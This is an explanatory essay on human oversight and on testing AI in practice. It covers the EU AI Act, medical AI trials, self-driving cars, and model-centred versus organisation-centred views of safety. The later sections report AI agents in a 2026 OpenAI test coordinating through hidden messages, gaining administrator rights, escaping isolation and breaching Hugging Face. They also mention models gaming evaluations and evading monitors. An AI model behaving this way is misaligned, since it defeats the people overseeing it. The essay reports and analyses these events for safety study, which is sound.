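Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. To the extent appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

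- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anybody acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

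These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A tool that repairs billing software would probably not count as high-risk.

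The list covers much of what Bainbridge thought a supervisor needed, but knowing about over-reliance does little to prevent it. Uber had given its operator three weeks of training, in a programme that included practice with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The Act also doesn't state how well a supervisor must understand the system. A company could give a supervisor a clear display and a stop button but still assign her too many cases to examine. She might then have a good argument that the company had not given her the support Article 26 requires, but she would have to win it against her employer.

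### Keeping the organisation in the loop

Herrmann thinks that discussion of human oversight focuses too much on one person at a screen. His 2026 chapter develops "keeping the organization in the loop", an idea he and Sabine Pfeiffer proposed in 2023, through two case studies of AI that predicts when machines will need maintenance. He recommends that specialists interpret the system's output together, adjust how they work and refine the rules for improving it.

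At the software company, reviewers, support staff and the agent's administrator might meet every week to discuss rejected changes and customers' complaints. They could then rewrite the agent's instructions, add tests or reduce its output, so that a reviewer short of time would not have to read faster. At Uber, a similar group might have asked why managers so rarely checked the recordings, and who had agreed to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

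Shared oversight can also leave nobody responsible for the checking, and an organisation may lack control just as an individual does. *Shaping the development and use of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of organisations that must supply good training data for the AI they commission but know too little to judge what good data would be. Herrmann accepts that his approach takes effort and that no single arrangement suits every company. His cases show what organisations can do, but they do not show that organisations doing it have fewer accidents.

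The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would make part of this easier to test. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them would have to understand each important part, though nobody would have to understand everything. If a part was not understood, the organisation could not release anything that depended on the work until the people responsible had learned it. Individuals would face no punishment, which is meant to keep the audits from creating new moral crumple zones.

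If a share *p* of the work would fail an audit, and failures are independent, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90. Bodkin and his co-authors designed the audits for the largest AI developers and acknowledge that they lack real-world experience with these audits. An audit would also show only whether people understood the work, so the software company would still have to plant faults to find out whether its reviewers catch them.

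## Do good test results carry over into use?

Planted faults would test the software company's reviewers, but the company also has to decide how far to trust its tests of the agent. The agent repaired nearly all the old faults in its trial. Engineers expect it to do about as well in use if they designed the trial properly, but field researchers expect it to do worse once people change how they work with it. Studies in medicine and road traffic can help settle this, because researchers there have both measured AI systems and watched people using them.

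### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses took photographs of patients' eyes and sent them to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's AI system recognised signs of this damage with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

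For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics where Google was trying out the system. Its designers had made it reject any photograph too poor to judge reliably. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses resented this when they could see no disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Slow internet connections caused more delay. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

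Rejecting a blurred photograph is good design in a laboratory, since a wrong result could lead to someone losing their sight, but in the clinic each rejection could mean a long journey and a lost day's work for a patient.

In their fieldwork, Beede and colleagues also learned what nurses hoped to gain from the system, which an accuracy test would not have shown. Several nurses said that doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one said, and she looked forward to having the system's results to back her up. Others wanted to learn from the system, because they could tell that an eye was abnormal but not how serious the damage was.

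The researchers changed the procedure during the study but kept the same model. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began reviewing the rejected photographs alongside the patients' records, so that only patients who needed the journey had to make it.

A simple formula shows why such a change can matter as much as a better model. Let *g* be the share of photographs the system accepts and *s* the share of diseased eyes it recognises among those. Let *a* be the share of patients with rejected photographs who still get a reliable answer from a specialist. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the share of patients with the disease who find out about it is

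*g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *a*

Suppose the system accepts 80% of photographs and recognises 90% of the disease in them, and half of the patients whose photographs it rejects still get an answer. Then 82% of patients with the disease learn that they have it (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). A better model that recognised 95% would raise this to 86%. Better lighting that let the original model accept 95% of photographs would raise it to 88%. If specialists instead gave an answer to 90% of the patients with rejected photographs, it would rise to 90%. These figures are invented, but the share of usable photographs does vary a great deal. MDedge, a medical news service, describes an American study in which 42.5% of the photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had trained photographers, while medical assistants took the pictures in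 primary care.

The AI system used in the Thai clinics remained accurate in ordinary use, though it is often cited as a case of AI that worked in the laboratory and failed in practice. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who checked its work, and the two were almost equally good at clearing healthy patients. The clinics' problems came from lighting, internet connections and the rule for rejected photographs, which the accuracy figure did not cover.

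Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings with the model and has licensed it to partners in India and Thailand. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant, Yin and colleagues had American ophthalmologists regrade about 1% of the photographs from 45 sites in southern India where the model was already in use. Regrading can show that a model has become less accurate, but not whether the patients it referred saw a doctor.

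### Testing a model and testing an arrangement

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with known answers. Researchers give the cases to a model and count how many it gets right. A trial of an arrangement also includes the people who will use the model, their equipment and the rules they follow, and measures what they achieve together.

Chatbots that do well on tests can do much worse in use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Chatbots identified the medical problem 95% of the time when researchers gave them a full written description of a patient. Volunteers who imagined themselves as the patient and asked the same chatbots for help identified it less than 35% of the time, and did worse than people using a search engine. The volunteers often left out important symptoms, as people do when they don't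 know which ones matter.

The volunteers were not ill, and the chatbots dated from 2024. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on the written descriptions would not show this, because those descriptions already include the details a chatbot would need to ask for. The software company has the same problem if every fault in its test comes with a clear report that somebody tidied up after the repair.

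Benchmarks are still worth running. The company can test an agent on a thousand old faults overnight and, if the agent repairs only half of them, skip a three-month trial with staff.

### Three warnings for sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient, but the first signs are easy to mistake for something else, so hospitals have tried many systems that warn doctors automatically. Studies of three American systems tested quite different things.

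Epic, which supplies patient records software to many hospitals, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients from somewhere else. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis. It would have missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight would have been correct.

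The Michigan team also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's documents had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the team found 0.63. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records, in effect accepting that the earlier results did not carry over without such training.

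The Michigan study tested only a model, whereas TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, also came with a procedure in which doctors opened each alert in the patient's record and confirmed or dismissed it. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged at five hospitals before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

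This is encouraging, but a doctor who confirms an alert quickly may be less busy, or may be looking at a patient whose sepsis is obvious and easier to treat. Prompt attention was associated with better survival, but the comparison cannot show how many people would have died if the hospitals had never installed TREWS. One of the study's leaders, Suchi Saria, had founded a company to sell the technology.

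*Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, describes the use of Sepsis Watch, a system Duke University Hospital built for its emergency department. Nurses from another team watched patients' risk scores on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctors about the worrying ones. The hospital had planned the calls, but not what the nurses had to do to make them work. A nurse often had to warn a doctor about a patient the doctor was treating and the nurse had never met. Nurses read the patient's record before calling, learned when a doctor would be too busy to listen, and worded the warning so that it did not sound like an instruction. Stephen Barley had seen CT technologists correct doctors in much the same way in the 1980s.

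Elish and Watkins did not measure whether patients did better, so their study cannot show how much this tact helped. It does identify something that another hospital could fail to copy even if it used the same model, for example by sending the scores straight to the doctors' screens.

Stronger evidence about sepsis warnings came from a trial of a system without AI. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran the trial in five Saudi hospitals and published it in JAMA in late 2024. In random order, 45 wards switched on electronic alerts that used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower on wards with the alerts, after adjustment. A good machine-learning model would probably have scored higher than this rule on a benchmark. But because the wards adopted the alerts in random order, the trial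 gave hospital managers evidence of what happened when a ward started using them.

### A new way to read mammograms

The best evidence that engineers can specify and test a whole arrangement comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that images scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, who still made the decision.

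Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to this procedure or to standard reading. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, they checked that radiologists were not finding fewer cancers with AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this analysis. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) report the results for the whole trial. The counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

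| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Some of these cancers were visible at screening and others grew later. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found. With AI, screening found 338 cancers and there were 82 interval cancers, so sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%.

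Before the trial began, the researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome and set out to rule out an increase of more than 20% under the new procedure. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure passed because the upper end of that interval is below the 20% limit. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although headlines tended to say so. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that the fall was not statistically significant.

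The higher sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. AI may have found them a screening round earlier, when treatment is easier. Some may never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could help to settle this, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time if AI mostly finds them early.

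Despite these doubts, MASAI counts against the view that tests of AI reveal little about its use. The women were attending ordinary screening, and radiologists read the images as part of their normal work. The researchers specified a division of labour, much as Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for any automated task, and compared it with the existing one. Field researchers could fairly say that the trial tested a social arrangement along with a machine, though engineers could reply that this arrangement was written down beforehand and worked.

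Screening also suits this approach unusually well. Every woman has the same kind of X-ray, the decision is whether to recall her, and a biopsy or the next two years will usually show whether that decision was right. The software company has no equally clear way to tell whether a repair was good.

Whether the results carry over to other screening programmes is less certain. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports higher detection with AI in two programmes. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German programme with 463,094 women, it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences could explain part of the gain. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled 14 studies of AI systems reading mammograms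 without a radiologist. The average AUC was 0.89, but they estimated that a new study could find an AUC from 0.73 to 0.96. They concluded that each programme should test a system on its own patients before using it.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Lund University that starting to use the AI software is "a rather low bar", because a hospital only has to connect it to its existing computers. That may be true of the installation, but the trial tested the software together with a rule about who reads which images. A hospital short of radiologists might be tempted to have only one person read the images that score 10, or to have nobody read those with the lowest scores. MASAI would not be evidence for either change. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, recommends AI to relieve pressure on radiologists, and the trial's results do not support replacing them.

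The result could also change over time. The researchers recruited women over 20 months, but radiologists who read with AI for ten years might lose some of their own skill, as the endoscopists in Poland may have. The final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined, and all concern version 1.7.0 of one company's product. A hospital that buys a later version has to either assume it is at least as good or test it.

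### Who goes first

Drivers often have to settle who goes first without speaking. A driver who wants to let a pedestrian cross may slow down well before she needs to, and the pedestrian steps out. If she slows late and keeps rolling, he will probably wait. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied how self-driving cars manage these exchanges, using videos that passengers and enthusiasts had posted online. The cars were Waymos, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and Teslas steering themselves under a driver's supervision.

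Brown and his co-authors list five things road users do that others can interpret: leaving a gap, changing speed, taking up a position, indicating and stopping. People combine these to make an offer, accept one or show that they are in a hurry. The self-driving cars did all five for reasons such as keeping a safe distance, but people nearby took them as signals. Some cars failed to give way when other road users expected it, and some failed to go when somebody had given way to them.

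In one video, a family of four stands at the roadside where there is no marked crossing. The car slows down, and the adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway for several seconds. They decide it must be waiting for them and start to cross, but then it moves off and they jump back. A passenger calls out an apology and explains that the car is driving itself.

A standard road test could easily miss this problem, because the car detected the family and stopped, and nobody was hurt. The problem was that the meaning of the car's stop changed once the family waved. An engineer who had read the study could turn it into a test in which pedestrians wave the car on and then change their minds.

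The study cannot show how often such misunderstandings happen, because people are more likely to post videos of odd or alarming moments than of dull journeys. The software was also from 2022 or earlier. Finding out whether the misunderstandings lead to injuries requires counting crashes over a very long distance.

### What the crash figures count

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's driverless cars with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). They counted crashes that happened with no one at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, regardless of fault. They used police reports and official mileage to estimate how often human drivers crashed on similar roads in the same areas, and adjusted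 for injuries that people never report to the police.

Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. At junctions, where road users have to work out who goes first, the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles.

Waymo did all of this analysis of its own cars. Its staff chose how to adjust the human figures, and some of those adjustments favour Waymo. But companies have to report such crashes to the US government, so outsiders can check Waymo's count, and the reduction is large enough that it would remain even if the comparison contained quite large errors. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Insurance claims and police reports have different weaknesses,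 so their agreement is reassuring.

The distance was still too short to compare deaths. American drivers have roughly 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 0.7 in 56.7 million miles. If deaths happen independently at that rate, the chance of having none is e^−0.7, or about 50%. A record with no deaths would therefore be unremarkable, and one or two deaths would not prove that the cars were worse than people. The results also cover only one company, in the places it had chosen to serve. Its rival Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

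The videos and the crash figures can both be right. A car that stops too readily will confuse people but seldom hit them, and pedestrians who find it odd may keep their distance. The crash figures are strong evidence, at least for Waymo, against concluding from the videos that driverless cars must injure more people. But injury rates miss some important failures. In late 2025 the school district in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses about twenty times, in some cases after the company had updated the software to prevent it. No child was hurt, so an injury rate would not have revealed the problem. The district found it by reviewing recordings from cameras on the buses.

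### What a test in the street leaves out

A test of AI in a real place can still leave out things that matter there. In *Testing ‘AI’* (2023), the sociologists Noortje Marres and Philippe Sormani argue that such trials often depend on help that the published results leave out. Marres's main example is a trial of self-driving vehicles in the centre of Coventry, England, in November 2017. It was publicised as a study of how the vehicles "interact with other road users", but a passer-by's video shows cones beside the vehicle, a fence in the road, a guard managing the traffic, and pedestrians who do not seem to know what is going on. The organisers had also installed roadside sensors and repainted markings so that machines could detect them.

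Marres concludes that part of what people credited to the vehicle came from the fence, the guard and the new equipment. She also concludes that the trial could not show how people would normally behave around the vehicle, because the organisers had rearranged the street to suit it and so stopped people from using the street normally. An engineer she interviewed thought a car could cope with other road users by learning the statistical patterns in how they move. In her view, this misses how two people in the street work out between them who goes first, which Brown and his colleagues saw in their videos.

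Sormani partly disagrees with her. He points out that a disrupted street is still a social situation, and he would rather start by describing how the people in it deal with whatever comes up. In his study of a self-driving shuttle bus in Switzerland, a passenger was admiring how easily the bus got through narrow places when it stopped abruptly for no obvious reason. The operator remarked that it did the same thing to them every time. Someone reading only the vehicle's log might have found one unexplained stop. The operator's remark shows that the staff already knew about the stops and were ready for them, and their readiness was part of how the bus kept running.

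This is a good reason to be suspicious of demonstrations, but it doesn't apply equally to every trial. The organisers in Coventry may have needed the fence only for safety at an early stage. Waymo's cars now drive in ordinary traffic without fences or guards, but they rely on detailed maps and on staff who can advise a car remotely in ambiguous situations. The cars had this support throughout the 56.7 million miles, so the crash rates describe the whole service, and another city could expect similar results only if it had the maps and staff as well as the cars. The MASAI researchers also changed the setting by changing who read which images, but they reported this, and hospitals that adopt the procedure can make the same change.

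The software company could use Marres and Sormani's argument as a checklist. Before a trial, its engineers could list each kind of help the trial will provide, such as tidy fault reports, an expert from the agent's supplier to answer questions, or reviewers with a free afternoon. The company would then have to either keep each one after the trial or run the trial without it. A fieldworker could add help that nobody had thought to list, like the shuttle operator's readiness for the next sudden stop.

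The company could also run a randomized trial like MASAI. Suppose it assigns each of the agent's 1,000 weekly changes at random to one of two reviewing procedures, and that 5 faults per 1,000 changes reach customers under the present procedure and half as many under the new one. After 20 weeks, the company should expect about 50 faults from the 10,000 changes under the present procedure and 25 from those under the new one. If faults occur independently, chance would typically shift the difference by about √(50 + 25), or 9, so a difference of 25 would be fairly clear. A reviewer who worked under both procedures could carry habits from one to the other, so it might be better to assign whole teams to one procedure each, but then the company would need more teams or more time.

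## Is safety a property of the model or of the organisation running it?

The software company's randomised trial would keep the agent the same and vary how people review its work. The company could also keep the review process the same and compare two agents. Researchers who focus on the model expect the choice of agent to affect safety more, especially as agents become more capable. Those who focus on the organisation expect changes to staffing, deadlines and the authority to stop work to have a larger effect.

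### The case for studying the model

Industrial safety developed around machinery that does not search for ways past its safeguards. An AI agent tries one approach after another, and some may break a rule. Suppose a test environment has 1,000 possible routes to the internet and engineers have closed all but one. A faulty program that takes a single route at random has one chance in 1,000 of getting out, but an agent that tries every route will get out. Engineers who relied on their experience with faulty programs would badly underestimate this risk.

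Model-centred researchers want to study a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in different circumstances, including when it could gain by breaking a rule. They call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Ordinary tests may not reveal whether a model is aligned. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Its 2025 edition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, described loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

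Developers have begun to publish evidence of such dispositions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and now plans to test alignment throughout development, even in models it will never release.

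### The case for studying the organisation

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the opposing case. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on drivers. Kroll and colleagues regard a benchmark as a test of one component. They consider a good score necessary, but not enough to establish that the hospital or company using the model will be safe.

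One of their examples is a program that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Black patients incur lower costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would introduce it. A test of how well the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

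Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters and think AI developers have not learned them. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators and users to take the blame. For example, an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could badly damage its bond holdings, and its risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced the bank to sell bonds at a loss, and it collapsed. A more accurate model would not have helped, because the bank changed its model when the results were bad.

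Roel Dobbe, whose work Kroll and colleagues cite, made a similar argument by applying lessons from Nancy Leveson's accident research to AI. In a 2023 *Science* editorial, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson also argued that AI's safety depends on social forces as well as technical design, and that technologists alone should not decide which harms count. An agent could do exactly what its operator wanted and still harm people the operator had ignored.

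Disasters are a selected sample, which limits what researchers can learn from them. Many companies rush their work and dislike bad news without ever having a serious accident. To estimate how much these habits increase risk, they would need to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

Kroll and colleagues also caution that appointing an official critic may not be enough. Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is only an exercise. The critic needs information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

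Kroll and colleagues take their most practical example from site reliability engineering, the discipline that large internet companies use to keep their services running. Engineers and managers agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. A target of 99.9% availability, for example, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the budget is used up, new features have to wait. Managers can usually overrule this, but must then hold a review. The agreement works because managers make it before they know which launch it will delay. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that downtime also costs the company money, and that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the pressure may have to come from regulators.

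### Can risk come "from AI"?

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself or concern hypothetical future inventions, because they think such questions distract people from how the parts of real systems interact. They have a point, since a model cannot delete a customer's records unless somebody has connected it to them. A company that thinks only about the model's intentions may forget to check what the model has permission to do.

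The best reply is that accidents do come from interactions, but one of the interacting parts can now search for weaknesses in the others. Chemical engineers need to know what chlorine does to the lungs before they can judge whether a plant's precautions are adequate. Similarly, a company needs to know what an agent will do when it is stuck before it can decide how closely to confine it. Kroll and colleagues are right that safe components do not guarantee a safe system, but this does not mean that good management can make every component safe.

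A developer also has to think about hypothetical systems, because it must decide whether to train a more capable model before that model exists. By the time there is an accident to study, the decision may be hard to reverse.

Some system-safety researchers accept limits to their own methods. Barrett and colleagues treat loss of control as a failure in a control structure, the model behind STPA, but their framework does not try to address alignment. It also leaves out systems with several AI agents, which turned out to matter in the Hugging Face breach.

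### Three methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They want developers to keep testing models, but also to look for dangers that tests miss. They used public documents to describe a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. They assumed the company already had monitoring, human review and restrictions on what the agent could run. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

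They began with STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for gaps in a description of how a system is supposed to work. They wrote that description from developers' published safety frameworks, related reports and legislation, and found about 50 gaps. The documents had much more to say about technical controls than about who was in charge of them. Four actions had no publicly named executor:

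- maintaining the policy on access;
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work;
- reporting incidents.

The documents also named somebody who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could reduce it.

One of the unsafe commands identified using STPA was an order to stop the agent that arrives after the agent has done the damage. This could happen without anything breaking, because the safety team is waiting for someone else's decision or the warning is sitting in a queue. With the 30-minute monitoring delay that Carlucci and colleagues assumed, an agent making one change a minute would make 30 changes before anyone received the warning.

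The team also used FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which asks how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. They found four patterns:

- Staff may relax several controls at once, for example by granting exceptions and removing alerts that never go off.
- The developer may install a new model but keep monitoring that was designed for the old one.
- The agent's own code and tests may gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
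- A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation along with the code may only check that the two match.

Controls that staff relax for the same reason no longer fail independently, and a benchmark for the model would not detect this.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge the limits of relying on public documents. A developer may have assigned all four actions to someone without saying so publicly. The documents also cannot show whether controls are weakening or how much the agent's explanations influence reviewers. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, which requires observation, but the team had only descriptions of how the work should be done. They did not rank the dangers because they had no data on how often each might occur. They also used a language model to suggest some of the scenarios and patterns, and they present the results as candidates to investigate.

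They recommend that developers record measures such as the delay between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions to the rules, and the volume of AI-written changes compared with reviewers' capacity. Fieldworkers and engineers could both use these measures. Developers could publish summaries and give an auditor the full records.

FRAM is also limited by its assumption that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. That assumption fails if an agent adapts its behaviour to avoid monitoring. This gives model-centred researchers a strong argument, because an analyst then has to know something about the agent's dispositions, which an organisation chart does not show.

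### Putting the organisation into a formula

Engineers who want to compare risks need numbers. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, start from a standard definition of risk as a list of accident scenarios, each with its likelihood and its consequences. They add a term for how well the AI, its operators and the organisation work together, which they call socio-technical alignment, or STA:

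*R* = STA × {(scenario, likelihood, consequences) for every scenario}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. The proposed estimate of STA has three components. The technical component covers how clearly the developers explain the system and its limits, the human component covers operators' competence and trust, and the organisational component covers training and safety culture.

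Flehmig and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps people fuel ships with liquid hydrogen. It warns operators if leaking hydrogen is likely to become flammable within 200 seconds, so that they can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers could improve this design by adding equipment that monitors the AI and checks its input. In the usual calculation, this equipment would typically lower the estimated risk. But Flehmig and colleagues point out that it also complicates the operators' job, so untrained operators might respond worse than before.

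Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original design has an accident rate of 0.010 a year with an STA of 1, and that the extra equipment lowers the rate to 0.006 before adjusting for STA. If operators' confusion raises STA to 1.5, the adjusted rate is 0.006 × 1.5 = 0.009, which is still an improvement. If it raises STA to 1.8, the rate is 0.0108, which is worse than before. The equipment reduces accidents only if STA stays below 0.010 ÷ 0.006, or about 1.67, so deciding whether to add it would require an estimate of STA precise enough to distinguish 1.5 from 1.8.

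Nobody can yet calculate a value for STA. A company can measure training hours and test operators' knowledge, but Flehmig and colleagues have no formula for turning the results into one. They do not know how to weight the three components, and they acknowledge that their example does not validate the term. A proper test would need accident or near-miss records from many installations, including some with similar equipment but different organisations.

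The limit of 2 also looks arbitrary. If reviewers at the software company are overworked, the share of faults they miss could triple, so poor working conditions can more than double a risk. Conditions also affect some scenarios more than others, which a single multiplier cannot represent. A careful estimate of an accident's likelihood should already include operators' mistakes, and multiplying such an estimate by STA would count them twice. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional formula can include social factors, but worry that people will overlook them.

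Their worry is reasonable, and STA may be a useful reminder to ask about training and culture. But in deciding about the coding agent, the company would learn more from its trials with planted faults.

### The breach at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 offer a better test of the two positions because investigators could examine both the agents' records and some of the company's decisions. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests without the safeguards it applies to the models customers use, since those would have hidden the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but gave them access to a shared service for installing software.

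The table separates what the agents did from what OpenAI had arranged or decided. It follows the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI had arranged or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May and June, mostly during training | Left each other messages in the shared service and used it to reach the internet | Gave many agents the same login. Some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended. An internal team noticed the messages and internet access in late May |
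| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | An alarm went off, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | Responders rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet through a new flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Ran the tests without the monitoring of agents' reasoning that it later introduced |

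Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on the right-hand column, as an organisation-centred researcher would. OpenAI had several chances to stop. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, although an internal team had seen some of them weeks earlier. This resembles what Kroll and colleagues call fragmented information about risk.

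The authority to pause work also mattered here. Carlucci and colleagues could not find it assigned to anyone in public documents. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause an activity after an alarm, and it now expects staff to pause if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The 30-minute rule resembles an error budget, because people agree on the response before they know how disruptive it will be.

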